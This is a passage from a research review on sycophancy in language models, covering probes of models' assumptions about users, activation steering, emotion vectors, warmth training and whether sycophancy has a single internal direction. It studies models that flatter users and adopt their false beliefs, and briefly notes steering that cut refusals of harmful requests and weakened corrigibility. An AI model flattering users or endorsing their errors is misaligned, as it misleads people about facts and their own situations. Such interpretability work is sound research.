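Many of these probes predict another model's scores. For example, a probe that predicts Gemini's scores from Llama's activations shows that Llama represents whatever Gemini based those scores on, but this may not be what Llama assumes about the user.

If the probes detect a model's own assumptions, its scores should be the easiest to predict from its activations. This was true of the 70B model, with an AUROC of 0.85 for its own scores, compared with 0.81 for Gemini's and 0.82 for GPT-4o's. But the 70B model's scores were also the easiest to predict from the 8B model's activations, so they may just be more regular. The 8B model's own scores were the hardest to predict from its activations. Cheng and colleagues plausibly attribute this to the poor quality of the small model's scores, but the results still provide little evidence that the probes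 detect something specific to each model.

Wording is the more obvious alternative explanation. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) finds that "advice", "should" and "how" are far more common when people ask for advice, and "hate", "tired" and "wish" when they vent. An average over every token in a message probably retains a lot of information about such words. Garg compared the demographic probes with a word-counting classifier, which made the probes look less impressive, and the same comparison would be just as useful here.

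Cheng and colleagues ran one test that partly controls for vocabulary. They took 300 prompts and added either "Assume the user is seeking emotional support" or "Assume the user is not seeking emotional support", with similar pairs for the other assumptions. A probe that only detected the words "emotional support" would give both versions the same score. All but two of the 63 probes scored the positive version significantly higher, so they respond to more than the presence of a topic, at least when the prompt states the assumption outright. It is less clear whether they respond the same way to a hint, because probes trained on stated demographic traits did so badly on natural conversations.

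Research on models' replies suggests that a user's implied stance affects sycophancy more than grammar does. In *Sweet Talkers*, Choi, Hao and colleagues (2026; not the Transluce team) rewrote 300 relationship problems as statements, conditionals, questions and commands. They also wrote a version of each that assumed the user was right. Grammatical form made no systematic difference to social sycophancy in GPT-5 Mini or Gemini 3 Flash, while the implied stance had a stronger influence. That stance was still conveyed through wording, though, and the researchers didn't examine activations.

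### Steering the assumptions

Cheng and colleagues then steered both models along these directions, with α ranging from −4 to 4. An automatic judge then rated each answer from 1 to 5 on three features that the ELEPHANT benchmark treats as signs of social sycophancy:

- validation, or how much the reply affirms the user's feelings;
- indirectness, or how far it offers suggestions instead of clear statements;
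- framing, or how far it accepts the user's premises.

The next table gives the overall pattern for increasing each kind of assumption.

| Assumption increased | Validation | Indirectness | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six expected to increase sycophancy | Rose | Rose | No consistent change |
| Seeks information or practical help | Fell | No significant change | Fell slightly |
| Seeks objectivity | No significant change | Rose | No consistent change |

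The correlations behind these results are mostly close to 1 or −1, which means that the ratings moved steadily with α. Correlations don't measure how far the ratings moved, and the change in framing was small.

Of these assumptions, emotional support had the most reliable effect. Steering towards it raised validation in every version of the probe, in both models. Steering towards "the user is right" significantly raised validation in two of seven versions, both in the 8B model, and had no significant effect in the other five. Steering towards "seeks information and guidance" lowered both validation and framing in all seven versions, although one of the framing results wasn't significant.

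Steering toward objectivity-seeking made replies more indirect, the reverse of what Cheng and colleagues had expected. They suggest that a model steered away from objectivity becomes more opinionated and so more direct, which makes sense because balanced answers often contain more hedges. They then left objectivity out of the group expected to reduce sycophancy, so that group's combined results reflect a choice made after seeing the data.

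If steering changes a model's assumption about the user, the steered model should also report a different assumption when asked. The reported score rose or fell as expected for only 17 of the 27 probes in the 70B model and 15 of the 36 in the 8B model. In the other cases, either the model's report does not reliably reflect what the steering direction represents, or steering changes the style of the reply without changing what the model reports about the user.

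Cheng and colleagues also compared assumption steering with direct steering, in which they trained probes on the sycophancy ratings themselves and steered along those directions. They measured the replies' general quality with a reward model, a network that predicts how people would rate an answer. The two methods reduced sycophancy by similar amounts, but direct steering cut the reward by over 50% at worst, while assumption steering cut it by about 10% at worst for α between −4 and 4. They conclude that assumptions are an intermediate step toward sycophancy and therefore a better place to intervene.

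This is promising as engineering, but it is weaker evidence about the mechanism. Adding αv moves the activations by |α| times the length of v, so the same α can move them further for one probe than for another. The advantage also depends on the training data. When the assumption probes were trained only on advice questions, the largest drop in reward was about 25%. The researchers warn that steering doesn't establish a unique internal assumption, because some unidentified factor may drive the effect and the directions may capture correlated features of language.

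Steering had much less effect on factual errors. With trivia questions, most directions did not significantly change how often the model adopted a user's wrong answer, and steering towards objectivity made this slightly more common. Only two of the nine assumptions significantly affected how well the model corrected false beliefs about cancer. The researchers point out that changing an assumption can't supply missing medical knowledge. The trivia result fits the evidence for opinion heads, which carry the answer a user favours. A model could adopt that answer whether it represents the user as wanting comfort or information.

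### What the sycophancy ratings measure

A drop in these ratings isn't always an improvement. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna answer 50 of ELEPHANT's prompts in several styles. ELEPHANT's original validation scorer flagged 94% of warm replies that reached the conclusion the evidence supported, and 8% of cold replies with the same conclusion. The framing scorer flagged 70% to 96% of the correct replies, depending on style.

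The team then had the same model write 200 deliberately cold replies. These scored very well on ELEPHANT, but the team's own automatic judge rated 56.5% of them as failing to respond properly to what the user had shared, such as grief after a sudden death.

In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite Reddit comments that told people they were in the wrong, so that the comments showed more understanding of the other person's view. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but the social sycophancy scores rose sharply. Participants in an experiment preferred the rewritten comments, even when they agreed that the person asking was in the wrong.

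Assumption steering most clearly affected validation, so it may mostly have made the same advice warmer or colder. Framing, which is closer to the model's judgement of the situation, hardly changed. Warmth is a reasonable response to someone who wants comfort. The reply is sycophantic if it gives up sound judgement to provide that comfort, and it may be misdirected if the model's assumption about the user is wrong.

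### The expectation gap

Cheng and colleagues argue that models' assumptions about what users want are often wrong because people want different things from an AI than from another person. They wrote 48 pairs of questions with GPT-4o's help. In one pair, the first question is "This headache is probably nothing, right? I don't want it to be something bad." The second asks which symptoms distinguish harmless headaches from worrying ones, and what to monitor. Crowdworkers chose the main kind of support for each question: information, esteem (such as reassurance) or emotional support (such as comfort).

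For the versions that implicitly seek validation, the answers were as follows.

| Kind of support | Question about a person asking | Question about asking an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Informational | 6% | 42% |
| Esteem | 65% | 36% |
| Emotional | 29% | 21% |

Esteem and emotional support made up 94% of the answers in the first condition and 58% (summed before rounding) in the second. Information made up 80% and 77% of the answers for the versions that openly seek it. The gap for real Reddit posts about whether the writer was in the wrong was 68% against 54%, smaller than the gap of 94% against 58%.

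However, the two conditions used different questions. In the first, participants read "What kind of support is the asker primarily seeking?" In the second, they imagined asking an AI system themselves and chose the support they "would primarily expect". The conditions therefore differ in whom the asker is addressing, whose point of view the participant takes, and whether the answer is about seeking or expecting. Someone may badly want comfort and still expect an AI to reply with a list of symptoms, so some of the 36-point difference could come from low expectations of AI rather than from a difference in what people want.

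In a follow-up, Cheng and colleagues matched the wording of the two descriptions more closely. Annotators judged what the writer of a text wanted, with the text described as either "a message" or "a user message to an AI". They again thought people writing to an AI were more interested in information and practical help. The team doesn't report a significantly lower desire for emotional support in this test, though that was the main result of the first one.

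Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did find that difference with matching questions in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They asked 228 people to describe a personal situation and rate how important several kinds of support would be, either from someone close to them or from an AI. Participants rated emotional support 0.77 standard deviations higher when it came from people, and esteem support 0.64 higher. They rated information about equally important from both. The gap therefore seems real, but in this study it arose because people wanted less comfort from AI, not because they wanted more information from it.

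Smaller studies support this. Most of the people interviewed for *From Content to Strategy* (2026) said that one reason to ask an AI about relationships is that friends and family tend to support them unconditionally, which discourages them from questioning their own judgement. *Inform, Coach, Relate, Listen* (2026) suggests that users who expect concrete guidance may find reflective listening inadequate from a model, although it is a respected practice among human counsellors.

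Cheng and colleagues warn that the expectations people report may not be their real preferences, and another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues gives direct evidence of this. In it, 500 people had short conversations with three unlabelled AIs, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, often because they felt it understood them best or found it easiest to talk to. A model trained on such choices might learn to treat users as wanting validation, whatever they report in surveys.

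It is also hard to say how wrong the models' assumptions are. On the implicitly validation-seeking questions, the models gave seeking validation an average score above 0.72, although the prompt described the model as an AI assistant. But most people also expected comfort or reassurance when they imagined asking an AI those questions. An average score and a percentage of choices aren't on the same scale, so the researchers also counted the prompts on which the sycophancy-increasing assumptions scored higher on average than the others. By that measure, too, the models were closer to what people expect from humans than from an AI. Cheng and colleagues hypothesize that this is because models learn from conversations between people, but they didn't test this by varying the training data.

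### Assumptions in long conversations

Misjudging what a user wants could matter more as a conversation continues, because each reply affects what the user writes next. Cheng and colleagues had three models score eight transcripts, each more than 500 turns long, from six people who suffered severe psychological harm during "delusional spirals" with chatbots. All three models gave higher scores to the assumptions expected to increase sycophancy than to the others. In GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, these higher scores rose as the conversations went on. In Llama 3.3 70B, scores for both groups of assumptions fell, perhaps because the model handles long texts less well.

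The rise doesn't show that the assumptions drove the spirals. Someone who becomes isolated and attached to a chatbot may really want more companionship from it, and a rising score would then be accurate. "Validation-seeking" is also a poor summary of what changes, because in 180 simulated conversations the scores for emotional support, companionship and belonging also rose in all three models, while the score for seeking validation fell in two of them.

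*Reading Too Much Into It?* (Fong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) varied the user's apparent need while keeping the facts fixed. Eight models were given 604 ambiguous social episodes, and a scripted user returned to the same episode over four turns without adding evidence. Some versions included signs of depression or social anxiety. For each interpretation, let v be −1, 0 or 1 if it is negative, neutral or positive about the user, and let c be 1/3, 2/3 or 1 depending on how certain the model sounds. The average of v × c measures how firmly the model sides with the user's self-image.

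This average rose from 3.8% on the first turn to 17.7% on the last when users disclosed no distress, and from 5.2% to 23.4% when they showed signs of social anxiety. In the last turn, the user explicitly asks for a clearer answer, which would make any model sound more certain. But the same request produced less certainty and less favourable interpretations when it was sent without the earlier turns. Fong and colleagues suggest that the models treat repeated questions as dissatisfaction with uncertainty and respond with more reassurance. Their evidence comes only from replies, so a natural next step would be to use assumption probes on these conversations.

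### Predicting what users want

In *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well six models could predict a user's expectations from their first message alone. They used follow-up messages as evidence of those expectations, since a user who replies "shorter, please" presumably wanted a short answer from the start. They extracted 34,876 expectations this way from 12,000 real conversations, or 2.91 per conversation.

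They measured coverage, the share of a user's actual expectations that appear among the model's k guesses, averaged over N conversations:

coverage = (1/N) Σ |E ∩ Êₖ| / |E|,

where E is the set of actual expectations and Êₖ the set of guesses. If a user reveals three expectations and the model's ten guesses include one of them, coverage for that conversation is 1/3. Even with ten guesses, the best model reached only about 40%.

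Li and colleagues' test is hard partly because it relies on follow-up messages, which show what the first answer failed to provide. Expectations that the original assistant met are therefore mostly missing. Some wishes may also form only after the user has seen an answer. GPT-4o was the strongest model tested, and the other five had 7 to 9 billion parameters, so current frontier models may well do better.

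The same team tried giving a model an internal signal about what the user expected. A second model read the user's message, and a small trained network converted its activations into a vector for the main model. This raised the average rating for meeting users' expectations from 2.17 to 2.37 out of 5 in Llama 3.1 8B, and from 2.39 to 2.50 in Mistral-7B. Ordinary training on better answers raised Llama's rating to 2.33, so most of its gain didn't require a separate representation of what the user wanted.

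Knowing more about the user doesn't solve the problem either. Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, built a research assistant that infers a profile from papers a user has chosen. They interviewed 21 users and had language models predict how satisfied those users were. The predictions were never better than guessing the most common rating every time. The interviews also revealed nine kinds of error that the automatic evaluation had missed, including profiles that overstated the user's expertise.

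When a message leaves the user's goal unclear, a model could ask about it. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) tested whether models do this, using planning problems in which Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models received only some of a person's goals. None of them asked about the rest, but the prompts told them to name the hidden goals straight away, which may have discouraged questions.

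## Whether expected approval or warmth drives flattering answers

A model that predicts what a user wants could also estimate how the user will react to a particular reply. If the model's activations contained that estimate and it influenced the reply, expected approval would be a direct cause of sycophancy. A simpler possibility is that the model has learned to associate a warm tone with agreement, so it flatters users without estimating their reaction.

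To show that expected approval drives flattering answers, a study must find a signal of that approval in the model before the user reacts, and show that changing the signal changes the reply. Most work on reading user satisfaction detects it after the user has responded, which is much easier.

### Reading satisfaction from a finished conversation

*UPSHIFT* (2026) describes satisfaction as a judgement by the user that can't be observed directly. The user's next message is only indirect evidence of it, because a follow-up may correct the last answer or just move on to the next part of the task.

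Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BoRP*, trained a probe to read satisfaction from real conversations with a commercial assistant. They gave a Qwen model each conversation with instructions to score it from 1 to 5, once with the score 5 already filled in and once with the score 1. They then subtracted the activations at the final token:

v = h(conversation, "5") − h(conversation, "1").

Both prompts contain the same conversation, so the subtraction should remove most of what the activations contain about its topic. A regression trained on 700 expert-scored conversations then converted v into a score. On held-out conversations, these scores agreed with the experts' at 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When the same model was asked to write down a score, agreement was 0.62. Only the regression was trained on the experts' scores, so the gap doesn't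 show that the model had information it left out of its written answers.

The experts' scoring guide shows that the probe was detecting user reactions already present in the text. A conversation gets 5 if the user praises the answer with words like "Awesome", 4 if they accept it and build on it, 2 if they correct it or repeat the question, and 1 if they insult the assistant. Sun, Zhang and colleagues warn that the method may work less well when a conversation contains no explicit feedback, which is the normal situation when a model is about to reply.

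### Reading which reply people prefer

A closer test gives the model a reply but no reaction to it. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) used a public Anthropic dataset of paired replies to the same request, where a person had chosen the better reply in each pair. The model was Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, which runs its layers four times for every token. A linear probe on its activations picked the preferred reply in 61.5% of held-out pairs, and a small nonlinear network did so in 64.9%. Simple rules, such as picking the longer reply, were right in at most 52.9%.

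These figures replace far higher ones. The first version of the paper reported 95.2% accuracy for a trained evaluator, but the test always showed the preferred reply first, and the evaluator had learned to pick the first reply. With the order reversed, its accuracy fell to 19%. Averaged over both orders, it was 64.7%. The first version also reported 84.5% for a linear probe, but the probe's test set contained mirror images of its training examples.

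The probe can detect preference in this model, but only weakly, and noise in the human choices may explain part of the shortfall. Even a better probe wouldn't isolate expected approval, because the labels record which reply a rater chose, and raters choose replies for being correct or harmless as well as for being pleasant. The test also doesn't measure whether the signal changes when a different user is asking.

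Earlier work has a similar limitation. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) trained small models on known rewards, then used probes to look for those rewards in the activations. One task rewarded text for containing more positive words, and the probe read activations from sentences such as "That movie was great". A probe can do well on this task by detecting positive words, even if the model doesn't anticipate a reward for writing them.

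### Emotion vectors in Claude

In April 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, which examines sycophancy through the model's representations of emotion. They built vectors for many emotions from Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations on short stories that evoke each emotion, after removing patterns that also occur in neutral text. The vectors represent emotion concepts and don't imply that Claude feels anything.

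Steering towards "happy", "loving" and "calm" made Claude more sycophantic. Steering away from them made it less sycophantic but also harsher.

The harshness suggests that these vectors control something broader than agreement, such as the tone of the whole reply, as one would expect if warmth drives sycophancy. But a model that stopped taking the user's reaction into account would probably become blunter too, so this side effect doesn't rule out expected approval as the cause.

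Other models have similar emotion directions. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) found an axis from unpleasant to pleasant emotions in two open-weight models, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.76. The effect on sycophancy varies more. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) built emotion vectors for Llama 3.1 8B from about 211,000 labelled texts. They then extracted two axes, valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to excited), and steered the model along each while it answered multiple-choice questions on which a user had stated an opinion.

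Arousal had a more consistent effect than valence. On political questions, the model sided with the user 78% of the time without steering, 61% when steered towards calm and 84% when steered towards excitement. Steering in random directions made almost no difference. Valence had a large effect on the same questions, where steering towards unpleasant emotion cut agreement to 47%. On questions about language processing, steering in either direction lowered agreement, from 97% to 91% for unpleasant emotion and 85% for pleasant emotion. If positive emotion in general caused sycophancy, steering towards pleasant emotion should have raised agreement or at least kept it near 97%.

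The arousal result also fits poorly with the finding that "calm" increased sycophancy in Claude. The models and tests differ, so neither finding refutes the other. Tone can matter much more in a free-form reply than in a multiple-choice question, where choosing the user's option involves little warmth.

Sun, Yan and colleagues suggest that emotion steering works partly by changing the odds of particular words. Words that open a refusal, such as "can't", lie in a different region of the emotion space from "Yes" and "Here". They have good evidence for this explanation in the case of refusals. When they froze the scores of 21 telltale tokens during generation, refusals of harmful requests fell from 86.5% to 26.0%, while freezing 21 random tokens changed nothing. They didn't repeat this for sycophancy, and the explanation fits their sycophancy tests less well because the answers are option letters.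 But in open conversation, a model could become more agreeable because "Yes" is more likely to be its first word, without any estimate of anyone's approval.

### Training a model to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, changed models' tone by training instead of steering. They took 3,667 replies from real ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them to be warmer while keeping the facts the same. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, on the rewritten replies.

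The warm models made more mistakes than the originals on all four sets of questions. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. Across all questions, the average increase was 7.4 points. When the user stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'.

Based on the last two figures, about two-thirds of the increase appears even when the user has stated no belief. Warmth training therefore made the models less accurate in general as well as more sycophantic, and only about a third of the increase is specific to agreeing with the user.

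Training by itself is unlikely to have caused the damage. When the researchers trained three of the models on cold rewrites of the same conversations, error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals to 13 points lower. The warm models also did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, whose knowledge score fell by 8.6 points. Instructing models to be warm, instead of training them, produced smaller and less consistent losses.

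But the rewrites changed more than warmth. The preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) instructed GPT-4o to add reassurance and validate the user's feelings. ELEPHANT counts validation as social sycophancy, so the models were partly learning a mild form of sycophancy and then extending it to factual errors. This makes the experiment a weaker test of warmth on its own, though the result is still useful because companies that want a friendly assistant may well use similar data.

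The effect also depended on the user's apparent mood. When users said they were sad, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 points above the originals', compared with 7.4 without any such message. The gap narrowed to 5.2 when users expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. A learned tendency to comfort sad people would explain these results at least as well as expected approval would. Expected approval could account for sadness and admiration, because a sad user may take a correction badly and an admiring one will probably be pleased anyway. But an angry user seems at least as likely as a sad one to take a correction badly, and anger had no such effect. Ibrahim and colleagues measured only the models' answers, so they can't say which signal was responsible.

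### Pulling warmth and sycophancy apart

Text can be warm without being sycophantic. When Isley and colleagues rewrote critical comments to be more understanding, the verdicts almost always stayed critical. But in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) computed difference-in-means directions for warmth and sycophancy from model activations and found that they partly overlap. The table gives the scores they report, mostly from Llama 2 7B.

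| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| More warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Less sycophancy and more warmth | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| The same, after separating the directions | 51.5 | 42.0–43.0 |

Steering against sycophancy cut warmth by more than half, similar to the harshness in Claude. In the last row, the researchers changed coordinates so that moving along one direction no longer moved the activations along the other. This restored some of the warmth, but it remained well below its original level.

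The third row is weak evidence that warmth doesn't cause sycophancy. The steering raised warmth by only 4.5 points, and sycophancy was already at 85, so there was little room for an effect.

### Approval-seeking without positive emotion

A 2026 forum post tested a natural explanation of the Claude results, that the "happy" and "loving" vectors make a model sycophantic because they contain some approval-seeking. If so, the approval-seeking vector should still raise sycophancy after the positive emotion is removed from it.

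The experimenters used Qwen 2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B and followed Anthropic's method, with 600 stories per emotion. They averaged the vectors for happy, loving and proud into a positive-emotion direction, and those for approval-seeking, validation-seeking and people-pleasing into what they call a compliance direction. The test had 100 prompts in which a user said something false or unwise, such as a delusion, a pseudoscientific claim or a bad business idea. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each reply endorsed the user's premise, and separately whether its tone was warm, neutral or harsh.

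Without steering, Qwen was sycophantic on about 20% of the prompts and Gemma on about 17%. Steering towards positive emotion raised both rates. Steering towards compliance also raised them, to about 80% for Qwen and about 62% for Gemma. So far, the results fit the approval-seeking explanation.

The two directions overlap heavily, though. In Qwen, the compliance direction had a cosine similarity of 0.74 with positive emotion, and in Gemma 0.72. Let c be the compliance direction and p the positive-emotion direction, both of length 1. Then c splits into a part along p and a part at right angles to it:

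c = 0.74p + 0.67r,

where r also has length 1 and 0.67 = √(1 − 0.74²). Steering along c therefore steers along p as well. Suppose that one unit of steering along p raises sycophancy by 10 points and one unit along r lowers it by 1. If the effects add up, one unit along c raises it by 0.74 × 10 − 0.67 × 1 = 6.7 points. The compliance direction would look like a strong cause of sycophancy although everything specific to it worked the other way.

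Steering along r alone lowered sycophancy in both models, and the replies stayed warm. When the experimenters did the reverse and removed compliance from positive emotion, steering along what was left still raised sycophancy. They conclude that approval-seeking doesn't drive sycophancy and that the cause is closer to emotions like happiness and pride.

The decrease is small. In Qwen, steering along r took the rate from about 20% to about 18%. The finding that r didn't raise sycophancy is more secure, and it is still striking compared with the 80% rate for c.

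The two residual results are also less independent than they look. Let s(v) be the change in sycophancy per unit of steering along v, and assume again that effects add up. Then

s(r) = [s(c) − 0.74 s(p)] / 0.67,

which is negative whenever s(c) is less than 0.74 times s(p). In other words, r lowers sycophancy if positive emotion is more than about 1.35 times as effective, unit for unit, as compliance. If that holds and both directions raise sycophancy, the remainder of positive emotion must raise it too, because removing a weaker, overlapping direction can't cancel the stronger one. Real steering effects are only approximately additive, so the second experiment was still worth running. But both results mostly reflect a single fact, that p is the more effective direction.

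### Why this doesn't settle the question of expected approval

The stories are the main problem. They depict characters who seek approval, and a vector made from them represents that trait. A prediction that this user will like this reply is something else, and a model could make such predictions without representing anyone as a people-pleaser. (The validation-seeking that Cheng and colleagues studied is different again, because there it is the user who wants approval.)

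A character who seeks approval usually doesn't have it yet, whereas someone who is proud or happy has often just received it. If Qwen does represent expected approval, the signal might therefore resemble the positive-emotion vector more than the approval-seeking one. Subtracting positive emotion from compliance would then remove the signal the experiment was designed to detect, which would produce the observed results.

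The vector r is also hard to interpret because an orthogonal remainder is what is left of a vector after subtraction, which need not be a pure version of the concept in the vector's name. If wanting to be liked normally involves friendliness, then approval-seeking without any positive emotion may rarely occur in text. The experimenters acknowledge that their "pure compliance" is pure only in the linear-algebra sense. The steered replies stayed warm, so r isn't simply coldness, but it is unclear what it does represent.

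The usual doubt about strong steering applies here too, because the vector added at the strongest setting in Qwen was half as long as a typical activation in that layer.

The experiment counts against the theory that a separate approval-seeking trait causes sycophancy and positive emotion only comes along with it. It also complicates the idea that any warm state makes a model agreeable, because r kept the replies warm without making them more sycophantic. It does not show whether the model predicts the user's reaction.

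### How to measure expected approval

There is a template for measuring an expectation in activations, although it concerns correct answers and not approval. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained a probe to estimate a model's chance of solving a problem,

V(s) = E[r | s],

where s is the text so far and r is 1 if the final answer turns out right and 0 if it doesn't. The probe had moderate success even before the model had written anything. When the researchers zeroed the 1% of neurons that mattered most to the probe in one layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, its accuracy on mathematics fell from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Xu and colleagues caution that the chosen neurons may overlap with ones whose activations are unusually large, and removing those could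 do damage for other reasons.

For approval, the quantity would be A(s) = E[a | s], where a is 1 if the user reacts favourably. One number per conversation isn't enough, though, because a model that acts on expected approval has to compare replies. An experimenter could give the model the same request with two possible openings, one agreeing with the user and one correcting them, and calculate

D = A(agree) − A(correct).

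D might be 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 for a user who resents correction and 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3 for one who welcomes it. Both users should state the same opinion in the same words and differ only in how they responded to criticism earlier in the conversation. A probe that detects only the opinion or the warmth of the reply would then give the same D for both.

The labels are hard to get because users react only to the reply they receive. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) has a model sort the reactions in real chats into praise, critique and neutral. This provides some labels, but mild approval such as "ok that works" counts as neutral. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) asks a simulated user how they would have replied to drafts they never saw, and trains an assistant to predict those replies. This supplies the missing comparisons, but the probe may learn the simulator's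 habits. An assistant trained this way would also be a useful positive control, because it has learned to anticipate reactions and a good probe should detect that.

To test causation, an experimenter would take unsteered runs in which the model flatters the user who resents correction and patch in the approval signal from the matching runs with the other user. If expected approval drives the flattery, the model should then correct the first user more often. Steering towards warmth should instead make the model agree more with both users, including the one who would dislike it.

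One confound would remain, because a user who welcomes criticism has in effect asked for it, and the model may just be following that request. The most informative cases would therefore be users who ask for blunt feedback but have reacted angrily every time they got it. With these users, the model would have to criticise to follow the request but hold back to maximise approval.

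## Whether sycophancy has one internal direction, several or none

In many steering experiments, researchers treat sycophancy as a single quantity that they can increase or decrease along one direction. If that were right, a developer could find the direction once, weaken it, and expect less flattery, deference to users' opinions and caving to pushback. If each behaviour has its own direction, weakening one could leave the others unchanged.

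### The original sycophancy vector

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, introduced the method behind much of this work. Contrastive activation addition starts from questions with two options, one of which agrees with the user. The researchers append each answer letter in turn and record the activation at that letter. The steering vector is the average difference:

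v = average of [h(question, agreeing letter) − h(question, other letter)].

The two prompts in a pair differ only in the answer letter, so the subtraction removes most of what is specific to the question. The difference also reflects the letters themselves, but this effect cancels across pairs if the agreeing answer is A as often as B. The researchers steer the model by adding a multiple of v at every token after the user's prompt.

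The sycophancy vector for Llama 2 Chat came from Perez and colleagues' questions about politics and natural language processing. When a user proposed eating only dessert at every meal, the 7-billion-parameter model called this a great idea if the vector was added, and warned about sugar and fat if it was subtracted.

The multiple-choice results were weaker. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the average probability of the sycophantic answer was 0.63 without steering, 0.56 with the vector subtracted and 0.60 with it added, so steering in either direction lowered it. The same method worked far better for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept changes to itself. Subtracting the corrigibility vector lowered the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.45, and adding the vector raised it to 0.83.

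Panickssery and colleagues didn't test whether sycophancy has only one direction, but later studies often extracted a single vector and treated it as the sycophancy direction. Vennemeyer and colleagues point out that such a vector can work even if sycophancy consists of several behaviours. A vector averaged over mixed examples overlaps with the direction for each behaviour, so adding it shifts all of them a little.

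Steering vectors built for other purposes can also reduce sycophancy. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steered models with existing vectors for roles such as Skeptic and Judge. Aamir and Bin Adil report that the vectors for doubting roles reduced sycophancy 68% to 98% as much as a vector built for that purpose, while pointing in a largely unrelated direction. So the fact that steering along a direction reduces sycophancy doesn't show that this direction normally produces it.

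### Genuine agreement, sycophantic agreement and praise

Vennemeyer and colleagues looked for separate directions by sorting replies into four groups.

| | Reply is correct | Reply is incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user | Genuine agreement | Sycophantic agreement |
| Disagrees with the user | Correct disagreement | Incorrect disagreement |

The study used arithmetic problems and eight sets of simple facts. It counted the model as knowing an answer only if the right answer was at least 2.7 times as likely as the runner-up under a neutral prompt, kept that lead when the question was rephrased, and appeared in more than 80% of 50 samples. The study also added praise to some replies, independently of whether the reply was right.

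The direction for each behaviour was the difference in mean activation, taken at the end of the reply, between replies that showed the behaviour and all the others. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, these directions separated agreement from disagreement but not genuine from sycophantic agreement, whose directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.99. That similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose moderately from layer 30. In the middle layers, the directions distinguished the two kinds of agreement with an AUROC above 0.97. The direction for praise was nearly orthogonal to both throughout, with a cosine similarity below 0.2.

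Steering was also selective. Moving Qwen3-30B along the sycophantic-agreement direction changed that behaviour 23 times as much as the other two behaviours, on average across layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the ratio was about 7. The directions still worked after the team removed any overlap with the other two behaviours.

The independence of praise is the least surprising result, because a reply that calls someone brilliant contains different words from one that doesn't. The test of steering was also narrow, since the model had to complete the phrase "you are" and a classifier judged the adjective. This shows that a model can choose a flattering word without changing its arithmetic answers, but it is weaker evidence about subtler flattery, such as overrating someone's business plan.

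The team also steered the model on TruthfulQA questions, without filtering for what it knew. Before steering, the model agreed with false claims in 49.8% of cases (sycophantic agreement) and with true claims in 6.2% (genuine agreement). Steering against sycophantic agreement lowered these rates by 4.5 and 0.2 percentage points, respectively. The first drop is more than 20 times the second in percentage points, but only about 3 times as large relative to the starting rates (9% versus 3%).

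### A distinct state, or truth plus agreement

A simpler explanation, which the labels don't rule out, is that the model has no separate sycophantic state. Sycophantic agreement is by definition agreement with something false, so a model could distinguish it from genuine agreement using one signal for "this reply agrees with the user" and another for "this reply is correct".

Suppose the activations contain a vector a whenever the reply agrees with the user and a vector t whenever it is correct, with a and t at right angles. Leaving out whatever the four groups share, their averages are

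- genuine agreement: a + t
- sycophantic agreement: a
- correct disagreement: t
- incorrect disagreement: 0

If the groups are equally large, subtracting the average of the other three from each kind of agreement gives

w(sycophantic) = ⅔(a − t),  w(genuine) = ⅔(a + t).

The cosine similarity between these two directions is

cos = (|a|² − |t|²) / (|a|² + |t|²).

In early layers, where the model barely represents whether the reply is correct, t is small and the similarity is close to 1. When t reaches about 0.93 times the length of a, the similarity falls to 0.07. Two ordinary signals can therefore reproduce this drop, the study's most striking result.

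The directions a and t can also reproduce the selective steering. Adding a − t favours false replies that agree with the user. When the user's claim is true, a makes agreement more likely and −t makes it less likely, so genuine agreement changes little.

Vennemeyer and colleagues argue that separating and steering the behaviours independently is enough to reject a single mechanism. That is fair if the single mechanism is an agreement signal that ignores truth. But their results don't show that the model has a state specific to sycophancy. A direct test would compare the effect of correctness in replies that agree with its effect in replies that disagree:

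remainder = (genuine agreement − sycophantic agreement) − (correct disagreement − incorrect disagreement).

If there are only the two signals, both brackets equal t and the remainder is zero. A clear remainder that also appeared on new questions would be evidence for something beyond those two signals.

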